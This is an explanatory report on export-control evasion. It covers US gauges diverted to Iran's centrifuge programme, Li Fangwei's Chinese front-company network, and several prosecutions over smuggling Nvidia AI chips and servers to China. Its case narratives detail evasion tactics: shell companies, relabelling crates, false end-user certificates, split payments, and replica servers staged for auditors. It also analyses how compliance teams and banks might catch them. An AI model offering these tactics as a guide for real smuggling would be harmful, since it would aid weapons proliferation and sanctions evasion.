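The Iranians had asked for small lots because a large order might alarm MKS or the American government. Albright and colleagues write that by 2008 or 2009 a request for more than 50 gauges would have prompted European companies and governments to investigate. Under MKS's procedures, the Shanghai staff should have sent the inquiry for 790 gauges to headquarters in Andover. They handled it themselves, so headquarters never saw the number most likely to expose the buyer. Headquarters could have noticed that Shanghai was ordering unusually many gauges, but a successful sales office would have done the same.

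Cheng removed the serial numbers in Shanghai and sent the gauges through Hong Kong to Tehran by commercial courier. This made them harder to trace, but in April 2011 the Iranian purchasers asked whether gauges without labels really came from an American factory. Cheng had been sending Jamili photographs as reassurance, and at least one later became a government exhibit.

Buying the gauges secretly also cost more. Cheng paid nearly $1,800 per gauge in his first orders, when legitimate customers paid about $1,000 to $1,200. Eyvaz and Jamili paid him more than $1.8 million in all, partly through banks in the United Arab Emirates and Turkey.

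### Two prison sentences

American agents arrested Hu at his hotel in May 2012, when he was in Massachusetts on business. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to export the gauges illegally and received 34 months in prison. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*, he admitted delivering more than $6.5 million worth of gauges to unauthorised customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *In the Matter of* (2016) barred him from dealing in American exports until July 2024.

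Cheng's supply ended when British authorities arrested him on 7 February 2014, as the U.S. Department of Justice reported in *Chinese National Detained in United Kingdom for Illegally Exporting U.S. Manufactured Parts* (2014). He had flown to London, reportedly to watch a football match. Britain extradited him that December, and a year later he pleaded guilty to six counts. He admitted causing the export of 185 gauges in 2009, according to ICE's *Chinese national pleads guilty in Boston to supplying Iran with materials* (2015). The larger total of 1,185 gauges comes from the sentencing stage. The judge sentenced him to nine years in prison on 27 January 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*.

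Eleven days earlier, prosecutors had dropped the charges against Jamili, the Iranian who had placed the orders with Cheng, as part of a prisoner exchange with Iran. Cheng, the Chinese broker, who got nine years, appealed, and his lawyer argued that he would not have pleaded guilty had he known about the dropped charges. Prosecutors could reach Hu and Cheng only because both men left China. At a workshop in 2015, a Chinese official criticised the United States for pursuing Chinese citizens, and the industrialists in the audience applauded.

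MKS cooperated with the investigation and was not a target. King's College London's *UK arrest following supply of US-origin pressure transducers to Iran* (2014) praises the company for introducing a compliance system called "controlled delivery".

### Li Fangwei's companies

Cheng depended on one American manufacturer, so a single arrest could cut him off. Li Fangwei (also known as Karl Lee), a businessman from Dalian in north-eastern China, has been much harder to stop. American prosecutors accuse him of being a principal contributor to Iran's ballistic missile programme, but no American court has tried him.

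Li founded his first company, LIMMT Economic and Trade, in 1998. The State Department sanctioned it in 2004, and the Treasury barred Americans from doing business with it in 2006 and with Li himself in 2009. According to The Diplomat's *Wanted* (2014), Li several times set up new companies soon after the United States had sanctioned old ones, and he sometimes let the old ones' business licences lapse. The article also reports that in 2008 the Chinese authorities stopped him from registering companies in his own name, and that he then seems to have used the names of relatives. *Karl Lee, where is he now?* (Liu, 2018) reports that one registered shareholder was a dead woman, believed to be Li's mother.

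The network was smaller than the sanctions lists suggest. The 2014 American indictment named 26 companies. Ian Stewart and Daniel Salisbury of Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London that studies illicit trade in weapons technology, compared them with Chinese registers and found only 12. All 12 used at least one of two contact addresses. Chinese companies do not have to register an English name, so different translations could make one firm look like several. A few times, the United States asked China to act against firms that had closed or had never existed. The researchers' *Wanted* (2014) suggests that eight newly sanctioned "entities" were really four companies.

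The American charges rest largely on payments. In 2009 the Manhattan district attorney brought a 118-count indictment over the misuse of New York banks. Criminal Law Library Blog's *New York District Attorney Morgenthau Announces 118 Count Indictment* reports that the indictment listed aliases for LIMMT. Some were similar, such as "Metallurgy and Minerals" and "Minmetals and Metallurgy", while others were as different as "Blue Sky Industry". A bank that searched its payments for LIMMT's name would have missed "Blue Sky Industry".

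The federal charges that followed in 2014 allege more than 165 US dollar transactions since 2006, worth about $8.5 million. The US Department of Justice said many of the front companies used LIMMT's address or a close variant of it. A bank that compared addresses as well as names might have connected them.

Prosecutors also seized about $6.9 million from accounts that Chinese banks held at American banks. Li's companies kept their funds in the Chinese banks, where American courts could not reach them. But the banks used the American accounts, called correspondent accounts, to make dollar payments for their customers. American law allows prosecutors to seize an equivalent sum from such an account if they can show probable cause that the foreign bank holds funds subject to forfeiture. The prosecutors did not accuse the banks of wrongdoing.

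### Why a $5 million reward did not end the trade

In April 2014 the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to Li's arrest. Stewart and Salisbury called the reward unprecedented in efforts against an individual weapons supplier. But an arrest required the Chinese authorities to act, and by 2014 they had done little or nothing about him for a decade, despite repeated Western requests. Finding Li was a smaller obstacle, since in 2018 Liu could list his two most likely addresses in Dalian from public records.

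Li's network also controlled a graphite factory outside Dalian, Sinotech Dalian, which could keep producing goods to sell even if the network was cut off from American suppliers. Liu found that the network changed its officers and owners but kept the same main people, Chinese company names and physical assets.

After the seizures, the network brought a series of lawsuits in China, possibly to recover its losses. In some, it tried to force Chinese companies to complete sales despite the proliferation risk or objections from local export control officials, and then claimed damages for lost profits. The officials' objections suggest that Chinese controls sometimes worked locally, even though nobody shut the network down.

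American prosecutors say the trade continued. In an indictment unsealed in May 2023, they accuse Xiangjiang Qiao, an employee of Sinotech Dalian, of helping to supply Iran with isostatic graphite between 2019 and 2022. This dense material can be used in rocket nozzles and the nose tips of missiles. The Treasury had sanctioned Sinotech Dalian in 2014, and the U.S. Department of Justice describes it as a front for another company in China. The indictment does not name the end users, but the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) has no doubt that they belonged to Iran's missile programme.

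*Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) identifies another front company, Lexing International Trade, from bank records showing that its accounts received two wire transfers of a few thousand dollars each. Public sources had not previously linked the company to the network. The article also relays circumstantial evidence from a documentary that China may have imprisoned Li in 2019. The film crew found the factory deserted in August 2021, but a satellite image from that October shows a truck outside a warehouse, and Li's younger brother said the business was still running. If Li, the network's central figure, was in prison by then, his imprisonment did not end the alleged sales.

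### Newer fronts for electronics and missile materials

Iran's military suppliers have continued to use Chinese companies to buy American parts. In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) accused Baoxia Liu, Yiu Wa Yung, Yongxin Li and Yanlai Zhong of using companies in China to obtain American dual-use goods. According to the charges, which are still unproven, the end users were manufacturers for Iran's military programmes with links to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A case study by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) identifies the goods as electronic components.

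Networks outside China also replace sanctioned companies with new ones. Robert Kraaipoel and his son Niels, who ran a Dutch aviation supplier, pleaded guilty over exports to Iran. American customs officers had stopped one of their shipments in January 2007. Prosecutors say the business continued under a new name, Delta Logistics, until at least October, when the United States blocked exports to it.

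In 2026, Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risks, described a similar pattern in an Iranian network that supplies material for missile propellant. The United States had sanctioned nearly a dozen people and businesses in the network. Kharon identified nearly a dozen more companies that the network controlled and that still appeared to be operating, including food traders, logistics firms and a currency exchange. Kharon has a commercial interest in finding gaps in official lists, but Li's case makes the number plausible.

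### What gave the buyers away

Manufacturers are often the first to see a suspicious request. Around the time of the 790-gauge inquiry, Iran was looking for gauges by another route. Monterey Institute's *CNS Experts Quoted in AP Story on Iran's Nuclear Imports* describes how a Swiss manufacturer sold gauges to a company in Taiwan, which resold them to one in China, which sold them to an industrial firm in Iran. According to Taipei Times (2010), a purchase order from Roc-Master Manufacture & Supply dates from January 2009, and the deal at first seemed legitimate. The experts it quoted thought the size of the order strongly suggested that the gauges were for centrifuges. The Swiss manufacturer, the agents of MKS and the English suppliers each saw one part of Iran's demand, and comparing the inquiries they received would have revealed far more than any single order did.

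Suppliers sometimes publish what they learn. King's College London's *Targeted* (2014) announces an article by Salisbury and David Lowrie, compliance officer at Rakon UK. The article describes Iranian attempts to buy Rakon's military-grade oscillators, which keep time in electronic systems, and the steps the firm took to protect itself.

Refusing a sale is less useful if other companies don't hear about it. An American indictment accuses Mac Aviation, an Irish trading firm, of buying parts for Iranian fighter aircraft. One American supplier repeatedly declined its order for lack of information about the end user, and at least one freight forwarder also refused. Mac Aviation then allegedly found another forwarder to pose as the recipient. The father and son who ran the firm deny the charges. They worked from a small house in rural Ireland and, according to a newspaper investigation, invented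 employees to make the firm look bigger. A Rolls-Royce official who visited had reportedly expected a global company with hundreds of staff.

Watching manufacturers works best when few companies handle the product. Only a few firms make high-strength carbon fibre, but many distributors resell it, and Albright and colleagues say Iran has regularly exploited those distributors. Watching AI chip manufacturers has a similar weakness, because the chips also pass through many resellers.

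Analysts can use the IAEA's inspection reports on Iran's enrichment plants to estimate how many parts the plants needed. Albright and colleagues assume 20 gauges per cascade. The 58 cascades that Iran had installed by early 2012 would then have needed 1,160 gauges, almost exactly the number that Cheng supplied. The 89 cascades installed a year later would have needed 1,780. The assumption is rough, since it rests partly on a photograph of a pilot plant, and production cascades may use fewer gauges. Still, a large gap between known purchases and installed machines can be a sign that investigators have missed a supplier.

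Photographs from 2008 show President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad beside MKS gauges at the Natanz enrichment plant. Cheng's first shipment left the United States in April 2009, so Iran must have obtained those gauges some other way.

Nobody has explained publicly how investigators discovered the MKS scheme. Stewart, writing in The Diplomat, thinks the information most likely came from intelligence rather than the licensing process. Intelligence can be unreliable, and governments usually cannot share it widely. An independent body could have checked it, but the UN Panel of Experts that monitored the sanctions could generally investigate only cases that others reported to it, and nobody reported the MKS case. The UN disbanded the panel in January 2016, when the nuclear agreement with Iran took effect.

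Bank records were more useful in Li's case, because dollar payments left evidence inside the United States even when the goods never went there. They are less useful against a network that uses other currencies. In Cheng's case, the most revealing evidence came from his own computer, which also showed the code words he and Jamili had agreed on for the gauges, first "caterpillar parts" and later "electronic current indicators".

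### What research on middlemen can show

Project Alpha's work on Li shows how much outsiders can learn without secret information, using company registers, Chinese court records, trade data, online advertisements and job postings. Its researchers could match shared telephone numbers and follow a factory through several names, links that were missing from the American lists. This method works much better on a network with a permanent address than on a broker who needs only a rented office and a courier account.

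The researchers are also close to the people they study and advise. Stewart was on secondment from the British Ministry of Defence and had written a paper with MKS's head of compliance. The US Air Force Academy sponsored the study by Albright and colleagues. These ties gave the researchers access, but may also have inclined them towards accounts in which the manufacturer was an innocent victim. The court record supports that account here, since prosecutors described an elaborate effort to deceive Andover.

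A more serious limit is that these studies start from networks already exposed. *Chinese citizen's involvement in the supply of MKS pressure transducers to Iran* (Stewart, Stricker and Albright, 2014) linked thousands of diverted gauges to Iran's centrifuge programme, but later court evidence supports a figure of 1,185. Hu admitted that thousands had gone to unauthorised users in China and elsewhere, and Albright and colleagues can only speculate that these included North Korea and Pakistan. Even after two convictions and the release of tens of thousands of messages, most of the customers remain unknown.

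## Small American companies that bought Nvidia chips for China

The manufacturer of Iran's gauges needed an American licence to sell them to China, so it had to tell the government who would use them. Some hidden buyers of Nvidia chips have avoided this disclosure by using a front company inside the United States. One American company can sell to another without an export licence, unless it knows that the goods will be exported illegally. The front then becomes the exporter and fills in the export papers. Prosecutors have brought cases over four such companies in Florida, Texas and California, and the Texas company has pleaded guilty.

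### A property company in Tampa

According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned Janford Realtor of Tampa, Florida, and used it as a front to buy Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of AI accelerator. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that the company's address in a Tampa office building was false.

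An order for AI chips from a property company should worry any seller, like the bakery ordering lasers in BIS's list of red flags. Prosecutors have also charged Brian Raymond, whose Alabama electronics company supplied the GPUs. The indictment describes him as the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell them, according to Fortune (2025). If the charges are true, the person who should have checked the customer was part of the scheme, as at MKS's Shanghai office.

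The goods allegedly went through Malaysia and Thailand, where FOX 13 reports that other fronts received them. Prosecutors accuse the group of falsifying paperwork and writing fake contracts, and say nobody applied for a licence. They count four exports, the first two of which took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100 is an older chip, about a third as fast as the H100 in 8-bit operations, so these were equivalent to roughly 125 H100s. Law enforcement stopped the other two exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 separate H200s.

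The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. That would pay for 400 A100s at a little under $10,000 each, though some of the money may have been for the failed exports. The prosecutors didn't explain in their announcement how the investigation began.

Agents arrested Ho, Li, Raymond and a fourth defendant, Jing Chen, in November 2025. Ho faces the most counts, including four for export violations and nine for money laundering. EconoTimes' December 2026 overview, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, still describes Janford's role as an allegation. It also reports that a court excluded key evidence in one of the five cases but does not identify which.

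### Hao Global's first order

The evidence in the Texas case is stronger because Alan Hao Hsu, who placed the orders, has admitted his part. He and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors call the wider investigation Operation Gatekeeper.

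Hsu founded the shell company Hao Global in 2014, but it did nothing until October 2024, when he began buying chips. Its registration date could have made it look established. Covering Katy News, a local outlet near Houston, reports that Hsu worked from a vacant office suite with a fake address.

The Wire China, a business magazine, gives the fullest account of the purchases, drawn from court papers. Hsu bought from Lenovo, a computer maker that also sells Nvidia chips and data centre equipment. In October 2024 he paid $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. He had acknowledged in writing that the goods could not leave the United States without a licence.

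On 12 November Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect the boards, and then sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". An international logistics company collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. Because one company handled the whole journey, an investigator would not have had to compare the papers of two forwarders, as in the invented order. But the company's records would have looked suspicious only to somebody who knew what Hsu had told Lenovo.

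Lenovo says this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court papers suggests that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Erich Grunewald, co-author of the study of chip sales channels, asks whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence. The question seems fair, because the customer agreed to buy about $160 million of chips through a company with no recent business, and a visit to the office in Sugar Land would probably have ended the sale.

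### Boxes marked SANDKYAN

Hsu's second known customer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, which held 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time he said the end user was an AI company in Thailand.

Fortune Global may have been a front for Shengda Global Service Technology, a logistics company in Shenzhen that specialises in data centres. On paper, its sole owner is Wang Lei. But The Wire China found that Fortune Global's website was registered with a Shengda email address. One of Fortune Global's suppliers had also called it a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. Fortune Global's website and Shengda's English one went offline after the magazine asked Shengda for comment. Shengda describes itself as a logistics business,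 so the chips may have been for another company.

Lenovo and Hsu split the order into three parts. The first was 32 baseboards, which BIS agents stopped in Atlanta on 24 February. According to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, the shipment had incorrect and misclassified shipping information.

Hsu then turned to warehouses in the New York area. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, whose company provided IT services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses, organised the relabelling of the chips there. Gong allegedly gave instructions in a group chat with 20 to 30 members. Workers covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels that read "SANDKYAN", an invented brand. One worker told investigators that they were paid in cash.

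Investigators found five shipments handled this way. The export papers described the goods as "adapters" bound for Canada, and they probably went on from there to China. A customs officer who opened a crate would have seen an unknown brand and might have believed the description. False labels mainly fool people who check boxes and papers, since an engineer can identify a chip by examining it or switching it on.

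In early May 2025 agents received a tip about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. The source is not public, though Grunewald says someone reported it "out of the goodness of their heart". An undercover agent watched workers relabelling chips on 12 May, and the next day agents removed more than $30 million worth of equipment.

Gong and the others apparently thought thieves had taken it. On 20 May a person connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to return the chips, but wanted a team to inspect them first. Prosecutors say Benlin Yuan, joint chief executive of a Virginia company called Asiacom Americas, organised the inspectors and agreed to tell them not to mention China. The inspectors included at least four Asiacom employees. Asiacom belongs to a Chinese data centre company, one of whose employees called Fortune Global its "best friend" in a group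 chat.

On 27 May the inspectors opened the boxes in front of surveillance cameras and compared the contents with photographs showing Nvidia labels. An associate then wired the $1 million to a government-controlled account. When three lorries came for the chips the next day, agents detained the goods.

Iran's buyers had the same worry about Cheng's unlabelled gauges. In New Jersey, a second company's employees had to enter a warehouse with many cameras to check the goods, and the checks produced more messages for prosecutors to read.

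Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston. Hsu agreed to cooperate, which could reduce his sentence. He faced up to ten years in prison for smuggling, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

Two shipments for the New Jersey warehouse came from a Massachusetts vendor rather than from Hsu. The Wire China reports that court papers point to other participants whom prosecutors have not charged.

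### What the $160 million measures

Reports on Operation Gatekeeper give several sums that are easy to confuse.

| Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $160.8 million | Chips that Hsu bought or tried to buy from Lenovo |
| $53 million | What he paid for chips |
| More than $50 million | Wire transfers to Hsu and Hao Global that originated in China |
| About $50 million | Chips that prosecutors believe reached China |
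| More than $30 million | Equipment that agents took from New Jersey warehouses |
| More than $50 million | Nvidia products and cash seized in the whole investigation |

The Department of Justice says that Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of GPUs. This figure covers everything Hsu agreed to buy, but he paid for only about a third of it. CyberScoop writes that his company sold $160 million of chips to Chinese businesses, which overstates what it delivered. Covering Katy News says that law enforcement stopped $160 million worth, which is also too high, because the same article says about $50 million worth got through.

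Hsu ordered just over 7,000 GPUs at an average of about $23,000 each, but at that price $50 million would buy around 2,200. Reports also confuse boards with chips. Covering Katy News describes the Atlanta shipment as 32 chips, but The Wire China describes it as 32 baseboards, which would have held 256 chips.

The chips that reached China and the equipment from New Jersey together come to about $80 million, far more than Hsu paid. The Massachusetts vendor's pallets may account for part of the gap. Prosecutors may also have valued some chips at more than Hsu paid for them.

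Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, doubts that schemes like this can supply the clusters of 100,000 or even a million GPUs that frontier AI development needs. He thinks the smaller quantities they do supply may still go to research institutions or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia disputes the military use, saying China has more than enough domestic chips for that purpose. Nobody has publicly identified the end user in this case. But 2,200 chips provide almost three times the computing power at which BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access begins to apply, so the agency evidently considers even smaller quantities worth controlling.

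On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to China, which made up two-thirds of Hsu's second order. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis told CyberScoop that prosecutors still have to enforce the law as it stood at the time, and that a black market defeats any attempt at strategic control. Her second point is the stronger reason to keep prosecuting, because a government that approves some sales can at least ask who the customers are, whereas even Lenovo did not know who Hsu's customers were.

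Legal sales may reduce demand for smuggled H200s, but they have less effect on demand for smuggled Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia line that was still under export controls when The Wire China reported on the case.

### Customers who did not pay

ALX Solutions of El Monte, California, was founded shortly after the October 2022 export controls began. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the company made at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight-forwarding firms in Singapore and Malaysia. BIS's list of red flags includes shipments whose final destination is a freight forwarder.

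None of the firms that supposedly received the goods had paid for them. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. Anyone who could compare the export records with the bank records would have seen the mismatch. But different parties usually hold the two sets of records, and the company that sold ALX the chips may have seen neither.

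That supplier was the server maker Super Micro. OpenVoiceNews' *Two California-Based Chinese Nationals Charged Over Illegal Export of AI Chips* (2025) reports that ALX bought more than 200 H100s from it and declared that they were for customers in Singapore and Japan. Coinlive's *US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports* describes a $28.4 million invoice that named a customer in Singapore. The invoice was probably for a different purchase, since 200 H100s would have cost only about $4.5 million at the price Hsu paid.

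An American export control officer checked on the declared customer in Singapore. Investigators also reviewed export records, business records and company websites. They then searched ALX's office and seized the phones of Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran the company. The phones contained messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade American law. The timing suggests that investigators already suspected ALX because of the records, and that the messages gave them evidence of intent.

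Authorities arrested Geng and Yang in August 2025. In January 2026 a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). The defendant was probably Geng or Yang, because the court, the charge and the amount fit the ALX case. In June a California federal court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for a similar conspiracy (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). This is probably the same case. If so, the sentence was far shorter than the nine years Cheng received for supplying Iran.

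Singapore and Malaysia were useful destinations partly because exporters did not need a licence to send the chips there. The November 2026 rule should make ALX's alleged method harder to use, but it would not have stopped the New Jersey shipments, whose papers did not list chips.

### Earthmade Computer

In the largest and newest of the four cases, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China.

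Earthmade had a much better cover than Janford. Its website offers a wide range of servers based on Super Micro equipment, and the company also appears to resell Nvidia products, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). A server order from such a company would look normal, though a large one might still deserve questions. Prosecutors have not said who made the servers in the case.

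In 2023 and 2024, Lui and others allegedly routed the servers through Malaysia and Singapore and submitted documents that named permitted end users and destinations. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. A bank that compared the country of payment with the country of delivery would have flagged ALX but might have found nothing wrong with Earthmade's payments. It would have had to ask why shipping companies were spending so much on servers.

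Two Chinese companies paid Hsu less directly, through intermediaries in several countries. CyberScoop reports that funds passed through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. Payments from these countries could have supported a story that the customer was Thai. But Hao Global received Fortune Global's deposit and sent exactly the same amount on to Lenovo within two days, so its bank could have noticed that it was passing on someone else's money.

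Prosecutors allege that in one Earthmade transaction, Lui bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur. They say another member of the scheme later told an official in Malaysia that a buyer in China had received the servers. This conversation may have helped expose the network, but prosecutors have not said what started the investigation.

The official statements differ on who the buyer was. An FBI official said Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, while Kovar, describing the 27 servers, mentioned only a buyer based in China. A sale to the state would make the case more serious, but the FBI official's statement, made at the time of the arrest, is weak evidence that the government was the buyer.

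The alleged $300 million is the value of whole servers, which include processors, memory and other parts as well as GPUs, so it isn't directly comparable with the $50 million of chips that prosecutors believe Hsu got to China. Lui faces one count each of smuggling, conspiring to violate export controls and conspiring to launder money. Each conspiracy count carries up to 20 years in prison.

### An order that failed

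Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to make a larger purchase than all of Hsu's orders combined, but received nothing. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that in October 2023 English, claiming to act for a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going there.

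In January 2024 English paid more than $20 million towards the order. When the hardware company prepared a compliance review, English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the emails. The company replied that Zheng's business was based in China, that American firms could not sell to businesses headquartered there, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list.

The chipmaker then did its own review and, in early February, could not verify the end user in Thailand. The sale was never completed. By then the hardware company had a signed certificate and a large payment, but a determined smuggler can supply both much more easily than a fake Thai company that can convince a chipmaker it has a use for 600 AI servers.

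A year later, Hsu also named an AI company in Thailand, and Lenovo still released the first 32 baseboards. The Wire China's account mentions no attempt to contact that company. The boards had already left the seller when government agents stopped them. Checking in Thailand would not have helped with Hsu's first order, because he claimed that the user was American.

Zheng and the others continued with their plans after the failed review. In March 2024 Kelly allegedly drafted a message inviting new partners to "act as a pass through partner for customers in China". In messages that prosecutors now have, Zheng told Kelly to remove every mention of China and added, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence[] against us." In April English allegedly tried to order 500 more servers in the name of a second Thai company and signed another end-user certificate, but that deal also failed.

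Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. This was more than two years after the chipmaker's review, enough time to approach a less careful seller. The charges against all three are unproven.

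## The Super Micro servers and the buyer called Company-1

Zheng's order for 750 servers failed because the chipmaker could not verify the customer. In the largest AI chip case so far, prosecutors allege that people at the seller helped disguise the customer. They accuse three men associated with Super Micro, a California server maker, of using a company in Southeast Asia to supply buyers in China. That company ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user. One of the men has pleaded guilty, and the charges against the other two are unproven.

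Yih-Shyan Liaw, known as Wally, co-founded Super Micro in 1993. He was a board member and senior vice president of business development when prosecutors charged him in March 2026. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer or its customer, which they call Company-1. Super Micro identified itself as the manufacturer the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*.

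### From the factory to China

Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the two men directed executives at Company-1 to order servers, and Company-1 ordered them from Super Micro as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then used a logistics company to repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

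Much of the paperwork for this journey could have been accurate, as in the invented order, except for the claim that the servers would stay with the customer. Harbour deceived its seller from outside, but two people inside Super Micro allegedly helped arrange Company-1's orders. Prosecutors say the two also worked with Company-1's executives on false records for the Super Micro colleagues who had to approve the sales.

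The Chinese buyers were therefore hiding mainly from the American government and from Super Micro's compliance team, the staff responsible for following export law. Only the brokers and Company-1 stood between the buyers and Super Micro, which is fewer layers of intermediaries than Iran used to buy its gauges.

According to the charges, Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers over two years. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but their announcement gives no total for shipments to China over the whole period. Reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as diverted. That may be close to the truth, since the group allegedly needed thousands of replicas to stand in for missing machines.

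The number of chips is uncertain too. In one alleged Earthmade deal, servers cost about $280,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy around 8,900 servers, or 71,000 chips if each server held eight. The real number is probably lower, because some of the servers contained the newer and more expensive B200. Even so, it would be far more than the 2,200 or so chips that Hsu's network may have got to China. This makes Heim's doubt that smuggling could supply a cluster of 100,000 chips look weaker, though he may still be right if the servers went to several customers.

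### Holds, audits and false leases

Super Micro's compliance team noticed Company-1 early, and the customer's rapid growth led to the first of several checks. In the quarter ending June 2024, the customer brought in nearly $100 million of revenue, according to Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), which draws on the indictment and unnamed sources. At one point, Company-1 was Super Micro's 11th most profitable customer.

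| Date | Check on Company-1 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Super Micro audited the customer and paused shipments | Shipments resumed |
| April 2025 | The compliance team paused shipments again | Super Micro quickly lifted the hold, and the $510 million of diversions began late that month |
| August 2025 | Super Micro's auditors inspected the stored servers | The group allegedly showed them replicas, and BIS requested a halt to shipments several days later |
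| December 2025 | The Commerce Department inspected the stored servers | The group allegedly prepared replicas again |

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the indictment also alleges Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the company's own holds. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Bloomberg reports that Company-1 paid for off-site entertainment for one of the auditors during the August visit.

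Chang is also accused of helping to produce false lease agreements, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for its purchases. The compliance team was right to care about space, but a lease is weak evidence because it comes from the customer. A power connection is harder to fake because the local power company would know whether a site had one large enough. A server with eight of these chips can draw roughly 10 kilowatts, so 8,900 servers would need about 90 megawatts before cooling.

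A board committee was also reviewing Super Micro's export controls in 2024, for other reasons. *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the committee examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to evade the rules. Prosecutors say the scheme was already running by then. According to the National Law Review, the committee looked largely at possible shipments to Russia and found weaknesses in documentation, tracking and training. A sample of 11 transactions could easily miss one bad customer, especially if the reviewers were focused on a different country.

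### Replica servers

Prosecutors say the real servers were already in China by August 2025. The group allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of Super Micro's machines, for the company's auditors to inspect. According to Gerut, the group organised a team on site to set up the replicas and arranged the team's meals and van transport. Each additional check therefore brought more people into the scheme, any of whom might talk or leave messages behind.

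Even if the replicas fooled the auditors, BIS requested a hold on all shipments to Company-1 several days later. The request was still in force when prosecutors brought the charges. Prosecutors have not said publicly what prompted it. BIS may have heard about the customer from Super Micro's compliance team, or it may already have been investigating.

The Commerce Department's inspection in December was a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly unboxed some of the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial number stickers, and packed the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them at work, and prosecutors have published the pictures. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection, according to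 the indictment as described in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

These preparations could fool an inspector who counted boxes and compared serial numbers, but not one who switched on a few machines chosen at random. It was also suspicious for a customer to keep buying servers while thousands of its machines sat in warehouses, because AI servers lose value as newer chips come out and a cloud company earns nothing from servers in boxes.

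### What could be seen from outside

Bloomberg's unnamed sources identify Company-1 as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and say the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several final customers. American authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any business relationship with OBON or Super Micro and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON for comment. The only telephone number on its website was disconnected, and building staff turned away a reporter who visited its official address.

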